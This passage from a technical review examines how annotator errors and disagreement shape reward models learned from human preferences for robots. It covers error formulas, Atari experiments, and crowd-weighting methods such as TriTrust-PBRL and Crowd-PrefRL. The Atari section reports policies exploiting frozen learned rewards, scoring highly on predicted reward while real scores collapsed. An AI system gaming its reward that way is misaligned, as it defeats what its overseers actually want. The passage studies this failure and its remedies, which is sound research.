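Researchers still use these older labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses synthetic labels for its main experiments and the Uni-RLHF crowd's labels to test learning from real people. More recent studies that recruit new annotators tend to be much smaller.

For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots after reading a task description and practising briefly. The page showed each clip's total reward above the video as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This shows that lay people do not just copy a number on the screen, but the volunteers' labels were not independent of the true reward, which a lay annotator on a real job could not consult when unsure.

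*CRED* (2026) learned rewards from lay people's choices and used them on physical robots. Participants picked the better of two trajectories in tabletop and navigation tasks. The instructions told them what to value, for example that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. Because the right answer was fixed in advance, the researchers could measure how well the learned reward matched it. The study therefore tests whether people can apply a stated trade-off consistently and how efficiently a program can learn it from them, but not their own judgement of what a robot should do.

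Lay people can also supply actions instead of judgments. *CrowdMAPS* (2026) had 47 people specify robot actions through a web page to train real robots by imitation. Twenty-five had no experience of robotics and another 14 had learned about it only briefly, although 43 of the 47 were students. They generally became faster and more accurate within a session, except on a drawer task that let them skip to a different version of the scene. They left the hardest versions until the end, so their later results looked worse even if they had improved. The same thing can happen on any platform that lets workers choose their jobs, and an employer who judged workers by their latest results would blame them for the difficulty of the remaining jobs.

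### When lay feedback was enough

Lay annotators did best when they could see progress in an image. Anyone can tell whether a microwave is open or a robot has reached the right room. FluidTest's outside annotators had a harder job because they had to imagine how a car would move from a line drawn on a photograph. In tasks between these extremes, people rely on a visible cue. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a volunteer judged the speed of simulated humanoids partly by how quickly one of them left the frame, which is a reasonable measure as long as every robot starts in the same place and the camera stays still.

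Simple questions also helped. For *Grana* (2026), 12 annotators used several methods to label 100 recordings of robots at work. Two reviewers accepted 76% of the numerical progress scores without changes. They accepted 96% of the annotations that only marked where one subtask ended and the next began, and these took 1.1 minutes per minute of video instead of 2.6. Acceptance means that an annotation followed the rules, which is easier when there are fewer rules. Still, a company that needs a progress score could ask people to mark the boundaries and have a program calculate the score from them.

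How the learning program uses people's answers matters as much as the question they are asked. The volunteer in the humanoid experiment only chose among reward functions that a program had already written. In one round the volunteer picked the second-best, which scored 6.36 against 6.81 for the best, and the rewards still improved from round to round. Each answer has even less influence in HuGE. By contrast, Metcalf and colleagues trained their policies mostly to maximise a reward learned from the crowd, with no new labels to correct it, and the policies fell behind during that part of training.

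HuGE protects the policy from annotators' mistakes, but it requires someone to specify the goal as a state, such as "the microwave is open." The instruction "open the microwave without slamming the door" also restricts the movement, and hindsight relabelling treats slamming the door and opening it gently as equally good examples of how to reach the goal. The policy can learn the difference only if people's judgements of the movement reach it in some form, and then their mistakes can reach it too.

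## How labelling errors change the learned reward

A wrong label shifts the reward model's estimate of how much better one clip is than another, which in turn changes the behaviour the policy learns. We can predict little about the outcome from the share of wrong labels unless we also know whether the mistakes tend to favour the same kinds of behaviour.

### Errors without a direction

Suppose careful annotators would choose clip A over clip B with probability p, and each answer has a chance ε of coming out reversed because someone pressed the wrong key or looked away. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator prefers A and records it correctly, with probability p(1 − ε), or the annotator prefers B and records it wrongly, with probability (1 − p)ε. The share of labels favouring A is the sum:

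p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, p′ is 0.86. With β at 1, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so it shrinks from ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82, but A still has the higher reward. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the rewards keep their order as long as fewer than half the answers are reversed.

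Labelling errors shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. At the same error rate, a gap of 0.41 (a 60% preference) loses about a fifth of its size, while a gap of 6.9 (a 99.9% preference) loses two thirds. The gaps implied by the labels also no longer add up. If A beats B by 2.94 and B beats C by 2.94, then A should beat C by 5.89, but the labels for the three pairs imply gaps of 1.82, 1.82 and 2.17. No set of rewards fits all three, so training produces a compromise that keeps the correct order but distorts the proportions.

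A low rationality parameter β has a more uniform effect, shrinking every gap in the learned reward by the same factor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who labels a pair of clips correctly 90% of the time. Halving β lowers that to 75%, because the annotator now chooses as if the clips were half as far apart. With unlimited labels, this scaling would not change the best policy, but halving β still hurt performance in the paper's grid-world test, presumably because the labels were limited.

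More labels can make up for random errors. When two options are almost equally good, an error rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a 10% error rate and 25 at 40%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels, and the scaling trend found with clean labels still appeared, with a slightly looser fit.

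If ε is known, training can also undo the shrinkage by comparing the labels with (1 − 2ε)P + ε, where P is the reward model's prediction. P can then settle at the true 0.95. The correction Christiano and colleagues used is the same formula with ε = 0.05, since an annotator who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong in half of those cases.

Some annotator habits have the same effect as random errors. An annotator who presses "left" too often might get 20% of pairs wrong when the better clip is on the right and none when it is on the left. If the page assigns clips to sides at random, the reward model's training labels have a 10% error rate that doesn't favour any particular behaviour. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this equivalence under stated conditions.

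### Errors that share a direction

Suppose viewers compare two clips of a robot packing a peach. In the fast clip, the gripper squeezes hard enough to crush the flesh under the skin, while in the slow clip it does no damage. Both peaches look whole at the end, and 80% of viewers prefer the fast clip.

The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of crushing the fruit. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which careful annotators prefer the better clip 95% of the time and 10% of answers are reversed. Each range should contain the estimated gap about 95% of the time, and a positive number means the better clip has the higher reward.

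| Labels for the pair | Random errors | Hidden grip force |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 to 2.9 | −2.4 to −0.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 to 2.4 | −1.9 to −0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 2.0 | −1.5 to −1.2 |

With 1,000 labels, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong order. Agreement among the annotators also looks reasonable, because two picked at random give the same answer 68% of the time.

The formula for random errors still describes this pair if ε can vary between pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines errors this way, making the chance of reversal depend on what the two clips contain, including details that are hard to notice. If people who could feel the peaches would choose the undamaged one 95% of the time, the viewers' choices imply ε = 0.83 for this pair, and any value above 0.5 reverses the order of the two clips.

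A dataset's average error rate doesn't show whether it contains such pairs. Suppose hidden force matters in 5% of a dataset's pairs, ε is 0.83 for those pairs, and annotators reverse about 6% of their answers on the rest. The overall error rate is about 10%, the same as in a dataset whose errors are spread randomly across all pairs. Yet a robot trained on the first dataset learns to crush fruit, while one trained on the second learns to handle it properly, given enough labels.

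An error can be consistent without being harmful. An annotator who rates everything a point too low still puts the clips in the right order. In experiments with language models, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in annotators' ratings barely affected a reward model's accuracy, whereas random errors gradually lowered it. The peach viewers' error is harmful because it favours one kind of behaviour.

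### How the policy multiplies the error

Suppose a policy starts out gripping hard in half its attempts, and training maximises reward while penalising departures from that starting policy. Training then multiplies the odds of a hard grip by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the extra reward a hard grip earns and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1 and a gap of 1.39, the odds quadruple, and the share of hard grips rises from 50% to 80%. If each new round of training starts from the latest policy and the gap stays the same, the share rises to 94% and then to 98%.

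The next batch of clips comes from this policy, which makes the mistake harder to correct. At the start, half of all random pairs show one hard grip and one gentle one, but after three rounds only 3% do. By then, most pairs show two hard grips, and without a force reading annotators will favour the faster one, which may well be the harder. If the company adds a force reading to the labelling page at this point, annotators will rarely see a gentle grip to prefer.

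These numbers are made up, but video game experiments have produced a similar drift away from the real goal and show when new labels can stop it.

### Human errors on Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained policies on nine games from preference labels and recordings of an expert player. In the main experiments with human labellers, contractors with no reinforcement learning experience compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and each full training run used 6,800 labels. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs.

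To find out how much labelling errors mattered, the researchers had a synthetic annotator make random mistakes at various rates. Error rates of 5% to 10% had only a minor effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Most pairs in that game contain no reward, so the model has few informative labels to average out the wrong ones.

Policies trained on the contractors' labels also performed clearly worse than those trained on error-free synthetic labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the gap to systematic errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes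 favoured letting the ball pass to get an easy hit on the restart. Annotators also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped the policy in unproductive, repetitive behaviour.

These choices are all sensible ways to encourage a beginner. A player who avoids dying will usually do better, but a policy that maximises a reward for not dying can do so by standing still. If the researchers counted every disagreement with the game's score as a mistake, the 5% to 10% includes some of these choices as well as slips of the finger.

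In a further experiment, the researchers froze reward models from successful training runs, so the models received no new labels, and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these policies did much worse than policies trained while labels were still coming in. The new policies learned behaviour that the frozen model scored highly but that earned few points in the game, and their real score collapsed as the predicted reward rose.

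When annotators kept supplying new labels, this kind of exploitation did not persist, because they could mark down the odd behaviour once it became common. The score still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. New labels correct the reward only if annotators can see what is wrong. Anyone can see that a character shouldn't be running in circles, but a crushed peach with intact skin can look undamaged, so new labels would keep reinforcing the hard grip.

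### Six synthetic annotators

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark that tests one kind of human imperfection at a time. It uses six synthetic annotators to train PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on four simulated tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Each result combines ten runs.

| Annotator | How it answers | Effect on learning |
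|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward | Fairly efficient |
| Stoc | Picks according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 | Often poor |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then reverses 10% of its answers | Often poor |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward | Fairly efficient, and better than Oracle on four legs |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close | Fairly efficient, and better than Oracle on four legs |
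| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | Not discussed |

The Myopic annotator gives each step of a clip 10% less weight than the step after it. In the walking tasks, where clips have 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. A robot that stumbles early and finishes well would look good to this annotator, as it might to a person who remembers the end of a video best. The benchmark paper reports no conclusion about how much this hurts.

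Metcalf and colleagues suspected that, for their crowd, declaring a tie can be more useful than picking a winner when the difference is trivial. The strong results of Skip and Equal are consistent with this.

The poor results of Mistake are consistent with the argument that random errors average out, because the averaging needs many labels for each kind of pair, and in practice a program usually has one label per pair. It is trained on a single answer, right or wrong, rather than on the fact that 86% of people prefer A, so it has to learn from similar pairs which answers to discount. In the walking tasks, PEBBLE had at most 2,000 labels, and a neural network can fit some of the wrong ones exactly.

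Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces each answer of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05, but it barely helped. They present it as following Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, but it shifts the reward model's predictions in the opposite direction to the correction that Ibarz and colleagues describe. When 86% of labels favour A, that correction raises the predicted probability that A is better to (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 90%, closer to the true 95%, while label smoothing lowers it to 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.05 = 82%. Both methods keep a single wrong label from dominating, but smoothing further shrinks a reward gap that labelling errors have already reduced.

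Some researchers have replaced the formula itself, though the failure of one remedy does not make that necessary. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which Bradley-Terry reward models deteriorated once more than 10% of labels were wrong. Its own method summarises all the preferred clips together and rewards the robot for resembling them, so one mislabelled pair has less influence. The paper reports consistent performance across error rates. Because the method rewards resemblance, however, it would still teach the robot to grip too hard if the preferred clips were full of hard grips.

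### Annotators who know different things

The simulated teacher Mistake is equally unreliable on every pair of clips, but people rarely are. A cook, for example, may judge knife work more reliably than driving. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore let the rationality parameter β vary with the annotator and the pair.

Four synthetic annotators each have a different area of expertise. An annotator's β is highest for pairs at the centre of its area and falls towards zero further away, where its answers are nearly random. Some pairs lie outside all four areas.

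They trained PEBBLE on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and walking on two legs. In one condition, the program sent each pair to a randomly chosen annotator. In the others, it sent the pair to the annotator with the highest β. They also varied which pairs the program picked: pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, pairs of similar clips (which are more likely to fall within one annotator's area), or pairs that scored well on both counts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

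| Annotator | Choice of pairs | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert annotator roughly doubled the reward on cartpole and more than tripled it on the walker. The walker result is convincing, with a difference of 631 and a standard error of about 93. On cartpole, the difference is 360 with a standard error of about 213, so the five runs per condition don't rule out chance.

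The experiment also gave the program every annotator's exact β for every pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that this would not be feasible with real people, whose expertise a program would have to infer from their answers. The result is therefore roughly an upper limit on what choosing the right annotator could achieve in this setting.

Uneven expertise can also change a robot's priorities, even if no annotator is biased. Suppose a spill truly reduces reward by 3 units and finishing ten seconds sooner adds 1. Annotators judge speed with β = 1 but often miss spills, so their β is 0.2 on pairs that differ only in spillage. A program that uses β = 1 for every pair will learn that a spill reduces reward by only 0.6, while finishing ten seconds sooner still adds 1. The robot will then accept a spill to save ten seconds. More labels will not correct this error, because they only narrow the uncertainty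 around 0.6.

Real annotators can do worse than chance, but the four synthetic ones cannot, because their β never falls below zero. Reproducing the peach viewers' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula would require a β of about −0.47. In this experiment, an annotator outside its area adds noise, while a person who cannot see grip force may consistently prefer the wrong clip. Finding an expert could help more in that case than these results suggest, provided that the expert can see the problem.

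### People who judge where a clip leads

So far, an error has meant an answer that departs from the true reward. When robotics researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, they also assume that people compare clips by their total reward. Someone who understands the task perfectly and answers carefully can still violate this assumption.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

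The researchers propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving. Let V be the most reward that the car can still earn from a given position. If actions have predictable results, then

regret(A) = V(start of A) − [R(A) + V(end of A)]

Suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first clip starts in safety with V = 0, has no reward and ends with V = −50, so its regret is 50. The second starts with a scrape already unavoidable, so V = −5. Its reward is −5 and it ends in safety with V = 0, so its regret is 0. The formula for choices is the same, except that negated regret replaces total reward.

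To compare the two assumptions, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Moves cost money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. But neither predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each option people chose a probability of 57%, and 0.62 to giving it 54%.

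Assuming regret also produced good policies more often when there were few labels, roughly 18 to 90. With about 180 or more, both assumptions led to near-optimal behaviour. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of labels specifically to help the total-reward version. Without that batch, it did worse than moving at random.

Even if every label is correct, comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every step leaves the differences between clips unchanged, but each step now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Researchers can avoid this by giving every attempt the same fixed length, but a real robot should usually stop when it has finished the job.

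The regret assumption demands more of the annotator, who has to recognise good behaviour on sight. Knox and colleagues note that it will hold less well where people lack expertise. A surgeon who marks down a robot for clipping too early is judging what the actions in the video will lead to, while a layperson may judge only what the video shows. A program that fits one formula to both people's judgements will misinterpret at least one of them.

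*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program reads their choices as total reward. The mistake may not be serious, because by definition the best action has zero regret and every other action has more. A policy that maximises the misread reward would therefore still choose well, as long as no unwanted constant in that reward makes it worthwhile to stop early or carry on forever.

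### Teaching people to fit the formula

Researchers can change the formula to suit people, or try to get people to answer as the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a similar delivery game. They aimed to change how people turned their goals into choices without changing the goals themselves.

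In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Seeing either number made people's choices fit the formula based on that number significantly better, and led to better learned rewards. But researchers can show these numbers only if they already know the true reward, and then there is little need to learn it.

The method in the second experiment could work in practice. Ten people learned to calculate total reward, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received no such training. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended formula much better, but only training in regret improved the learned reward. Training in total reward made it worse, which the researchers attribute to the limits on what comparisons of total reward can reveal.

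The researchers then trained new groups on one game and had them judge another. People taught to use total reward kept using it in the second game. Those taught to use regret did not, and they reported more difficulty concentrating. Even so, the untrained group's choices fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted total reward. Most people seem to use something like regret without being taught, and calculating it step by step may only tire them.

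The easiest change was to the wording of the question. With nine people in each group, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first moved choices slightly but significantly towards total reward and the second had no significant effect on them, but both led to better learned rewards. In a version of the game with random teleporting, they tried the decision-making question again, alongside a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither had its intended effect to a significant degree, and the new question moved choices significantly towards regret, although it was designed for a different formula.

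Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step, but their experiments used a delivery game whose rules a person can learn in a few minutes, and every participant knew the true reward before judging any clips. Someone comparing two videos of a robot packing peaches has no list of rewards and can't see how hard the gripper squeezed. Rewording the question or teaching them to calculate regret would not give them that information.

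## Combining annotators who disagree

Four people compare two clips of a robot clearing a dinner table. In one, the robot takes every glass. In the other, it leaves a glass that still has water in it. A waiter prefers the robot that leaves the glass, because a guest may still be drinking from it. A student agrees with the waiter but presses the wrong key. A cook doesn't notice the water because of a reflection, so she prefers the emptier table. A nurse notices the water but wants the glass gone anyway, because glasses left on the table at her house get knocked over.

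The robot that takes every glass wins three votes to one, although only the nurse wants it to take them all. Of the other two votes for it, one was a mistake and one came from a different reading of the scene.

A student who presses the wrong key by accident will probably press the right one if he sees the pair again. Slips like this are random, so a program can average them out over more labels or give less weight to people who make many of them.

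The cook will give the same answer if asked again, because the reflection will still be in the video. Adding annotators won't help if they watch the same video. They need a second camera angle, because whether the glass holds water is a question of fact that most annotators can get wrong. Some of the FluidTest annotators' disagreements were also about facts, such as whether a road was one-way.

The nurse's answer is a preference rather than an error, so watching again or from another angle will not change it. Someone has to decide whether the robot should follow her wish in her own house or behave everywhere as most people want.

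*RobotEQ-Video* tests how much people's judgments depend on what they can see. Annotators judged whether a robot's proposed action was appropriate after watching the whole video, seeing one frame, or reading only a description of the action. They scored worse when they saw less. Two people who want the same thing from a robot may therefore disagree because one saw less of the scene.

### Majority voting

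The simplest way to combine labels is to take a vote, which works well against independent mistakes. If five annotators each choose the better clip 70% of the time, the probability that at least three of them choose it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

A majority vote among five annotators is correct when three, four or five of them answer correctly. The vote is about as accurate as one expert who is right 85% of the time. A majority vote among nine equally accurate annotators would be right 90% of the time.

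This calculation assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently. If all five instead miss the same details and are wrong on the same 30% of pairs, the majority vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator.

Real crowds probably fall in between. If annotators all get the same 20% of pairs wrong and independently get 87.5% of the others right, each is again right 70% of the time. A vote of five raises this to 79%, and adding more voters can't raise it above 80%. Voting makes things worse on pairs that most annotators get wrong. Only one in five viewers of the peach-packing clips preferred the gentle grip, so a majority of five would choose it 6% of the time.

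Five votes on one pair also take as much labeling work as single labels on five pairs. A label from someone who is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits of information if both answers are equally likely beforehand. Five such labels on different pairs carry 0.59 bits in total, while a majority vote of five on one pair carries 0.36. Storing the count instead of just the winner raises that to 0.45, because a 5–0 result is more trustworthy than a 3–2 one. By this measure, voting makes most sense when there are few recordings to compare, as with a real robot. The measure leaves out the extra harm that wrong labels can do to a neural network trained on little data, which B-Pref found to be considerable.

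When people disagree because they want different things, adding voters only gives a more precise estimate of the majority's size. If 60% of customers want a delivery robot to hurry, a large enough vote will make it hurry for everyone, including the 40% who feel unsafe around it.

### Learning whom to trust

An ordinary vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method called TriTrust-PBRL that estimates each annotator's reliability while it learns the reward. They call every annotator an expert, including those who answer at random. The probability that annotator k prefers clip A to clip B is

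P(A over B) = σ(α_k · ΔR)

where ΔR is the learned reward of A minus that of B, and α_k is the program's trust in the annotator. Trust plays the same role as the rationality parameter β, except that it can be negative. If A's reward is higher by 2, an annotator with a trust of 1 chooses A with probability 0.88. With a trust of 0 the probability is 0.50, and with a trust of −1 it is 0.12. The labels of an annotator with negative trust are still useful, because the program can read them in reverse.

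The program adjusts trust after each batch of labels. Suppose the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, and an annotator with a trust of 1 chooses A. The formula gave that answer a probability of 88%, so trust rises only slightly. If the annotator chooses B, trust falls by about seven times as much as it would have risen. Trust therefore stays near 1 on average if the annotator agrees with the reward model on 88% of such comparisons. Random answers push trust towards zero on average, and consistent disagreement pushes it below zero.

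Annotators do not have to label the same pairs. Their labels all train the same reward model, so the program can indirectly compare each person with the rest of the crowd.

### Why reliable annotators must outnumber contrary ones

The predictions depend only on the product of trust and the reward difference, so a trust of 1 and a difference of 2 give the same probability as a trust of −1 and a difference of −2.

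Suppose three annotators prefer a walking robot that stays upright and a fourth always prefers the one that falls. The program can fit every label by rewarding staying upright and reversing the fourth annotator's labels. It can fit them equally well by rewarding falling, which trains the robot to fall, and reversing the other three annotators' labels. More labels from the same people will never favour one solution over the other.

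TriTrust-PBRL starts with the same reward for every clip and the same trust in every annotator, so its first update is close to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the labels. When annotators disagree, the majority therefore sets the direction of the reward, and the trust values then reinforce that direction.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data, without a robot or a policy. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 200 runs. A "contrary" annotator tends to prefer the worse clip.

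| Four annotators | All rewards start equal | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 contrary | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 contrary | 0% | 62.5% |

If the rewards start out large and random, they already rank some behaviors above others before anyone has given a label, and the method assigns more trust to annotators who happen to agree with that ranking.

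In a larger test, the researchers tried all 66 mixtures of ten annotators, each of whom was reliable, random or contrary. With equal starting rewards, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time whenever reliable annotators outnumbered contrary ones. Random annotators made little difference, so three reliable annotators could in principle outweigh two contrary ones even if the other five answered at random. However, having many random annotators made close cases less certain.

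### Results with simulated robots

The researchers then added the method to PEBBLE and tested it on four simulated control tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, opening a door, making a flat, two-legged, cheetah-like body run, and walking. On the first three, they compared it with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, which try to limit the damage from individual wrong labels. Each comparison used four synthetic annotators and ten runs.

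With one contrary annotator among the four, the sweeping robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On the running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random, because the other methods could also learn in that case.

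Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for an annotator who reverses every label. The comparison shows that tracking who gave each label helps when one person consistently reverses them, but it doesn't show that the method handles ordinary human errors better.

Experiments in the walking domain tested how the number of labels and the mix of five annotators affected learning. With 500 labels, two reliable annotators, two random ones and one contrary one produced a score of 533. Replacing the contrary annotator with another random one lowered the score to 263. So a consistently wrong annotator can be more useful than a random one, but this held in only three of the four comparisons of this kind, and the difference had disappeared by 3,000 labels.

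All the annotators were programs with fixed behavior. A person might act like the contrary annotator if they confused the "left" and "right" buttons for a whole session, but few people are wrong about everything. When the researchers made an annotator contrary only some of the time, the method's trust in it settled near zero or slightly above, so the method mostly ignored its labels and could not recover the useful ones.

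One trust value per person also cannot describe someone who judges knife work well and driving badly, the kind of annotator Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied. The peach viewers would get high trust values because they choose sensibly on most pairs, but nearly all of them make the same wrong choice on the pairs where grip force matters.

The method has a more troubling effect on annotators whose preferences differ from the majority's. If most annotators like a fast delivery robot and one consistently prefers a slow one, the program may give that person negative trust. It would then count each of their choices as evidence for speed, whereas discarding their labels would only ignore their preference.

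### Finding a minority

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates annotators' reliability from how often they agree with each other. Every annotator has to label every pair. The program calculates how strongly any two annotators' answers vary together, uses these values to give each annotator a weight, and takes a weighted vote.

A small example shows why agreement reveals accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each answer has only two options. The people with accuracies p and q will agree with probability

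½ + ½ · (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

so the 90% annotator agrees with the 70% one on 66% of pairs and with the 60% one on 58%, while those two agree with each other on 54%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, or 2 × 0.9 − 1. The program has recovered the best annotator's accuracy from agreement alone. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make all three worse than chance. Crowd-PrefRL avoids that solution by assuming that most of the crowd shares an idea of good behaviour.

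Knowing the accuracies matters because an ordinary majority vote of these three annotators would be right only 83% of the time, less often than the most accurate one alone.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points, and nearly always beat the best individual. Weighting helped most when annotators differed widely in accuracy. In a crowd where weighting made the labels about four points more accurate, the policies trained on them also did better on all three simulated tasks. Where the two votes were about equally accurate, the policies mostly performed about equally well.

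The same weights can reveal a group of annotators who want something different. In another simulation, 11 annotators wanted a one-legged robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After the robot had trained for 25,000 steps, the weights based on their answers to 100 pairs of clips separated the two groups, and most of the minority's weights were below zero. As in TriTrust-PBRL, a negative weight reverses a person's votes, so the program has to detect the minority group before it combines the labels.

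After 100,000 steps, both groups were choosing the same clips, because the robot had learned to move fast and jump high together and the clip with more of one usually had more of the other. But the researchers had trained it on an average of the two rewards. If they had trained it only on what the majority wanted, it might never have learned to please both groups. A company that wants to know whether its annotators want different things should therefore show them clips that force a choice between those things, and shouldn't take later agreement as proof that they all want the same thing.

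In a simulation of 150 annotators, 40 of them in the minority, a clustering program found the two groups on its own. Combining each group's labels separately gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority. A company could then train a reward model for each group. The study did not try the method on people. Having 15 people label every pair also costs 15 times as much as having one person do it.

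### Several reward models at once

Another approach is to let the reward model represent more than one standard. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mixture of experts, in which the "experts" are four component networks, not people. Another network takes a trajectory as input and assigns a weight to each component. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the trajectory's reward depends mostly on the first component's output.

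The labels came from real people, including the Uni-RLHF crowd of about 100 workers. On simulated walking, running and hopping tasks, policies trained with four components averaged 84.3 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while the same design with one component averaged 77.4. On five arm tasks labeled by ten people, average success was 74.6% with four components and 73.4% with one, and the single component did better at opening a door.

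The advantage also depended on the number of annotators. The two designs did about equally well when the labels came from only ten of the crowd's workers, but the single-component model fell well behind when the same number of labels came from all 100. Yuan and colleagues, a different group from the Uni-RLHF team, take this as evidence that people applied different criteria and that the components separated those criteria. They suggest that in the hopping task one component captured a preference for stability and another a preference for forward progress.

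Another of their experiments makes that explanation less certain. When they reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, the model with four components kept 88% of its original score, while the single-component version kept 74%. Four components also help with random mistakes, so their success on crowd labels does not show why the workers disagreed. The Uni-RLHF workers had followed written rules about what to prefer, which should have left less room for their own preferences than an open question would.

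PrefMoE also doesn't use annotators' identities. It chooses its mixture from the trajectory alone, so each clip gets the same reward whoever is judging it. It can learn to reward caution with glasses and speed with cushions, but if the waiter and the nurse disagree about the same glass, its single reward can't reflect both views.

### Choosing whom to ask

A program can also deal with disagreement before it arises, by choosing which annotator sees each pair. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Barnett and three co-authors that assumes each annotator's level of rationality is already known. The method selects the annotator whose answer has the highest value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the program's decisions. A later method by Freedman and co-authors can also infer the annotators' characteristics.

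The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much the choice of annotator can matter. Suppose two clips differ in reward by 1 and the program assigns each an equal chance of being the better one. An answer from a careful annotator with β = 1 carries 0.16 bits of information, about 22 times as much as one from a careless annotator with β = 0.2. If only information mattered, the careful annotator would be the better choice at up to about 22 times the price per answer.

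Sometimes, though, a less careful annotator is the better one to ask. Suppose the program already knows that clip A is better and needs to know whether the difference in reward is 1 or 3. A careful annotator with β = 3 will almost certainly choose A either way, so the program learns little from the answer. A less careful annotator with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so their answer carries about three times as much information about the size of the difference.

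Both calculations assume that all the annotators judge by the same reward. A program that always sends questions about feeding to the most consistent annotator may ask only the therapist, whose answers don't show whether the man being fed wants time to talk.

### Two ways to build a benchmark

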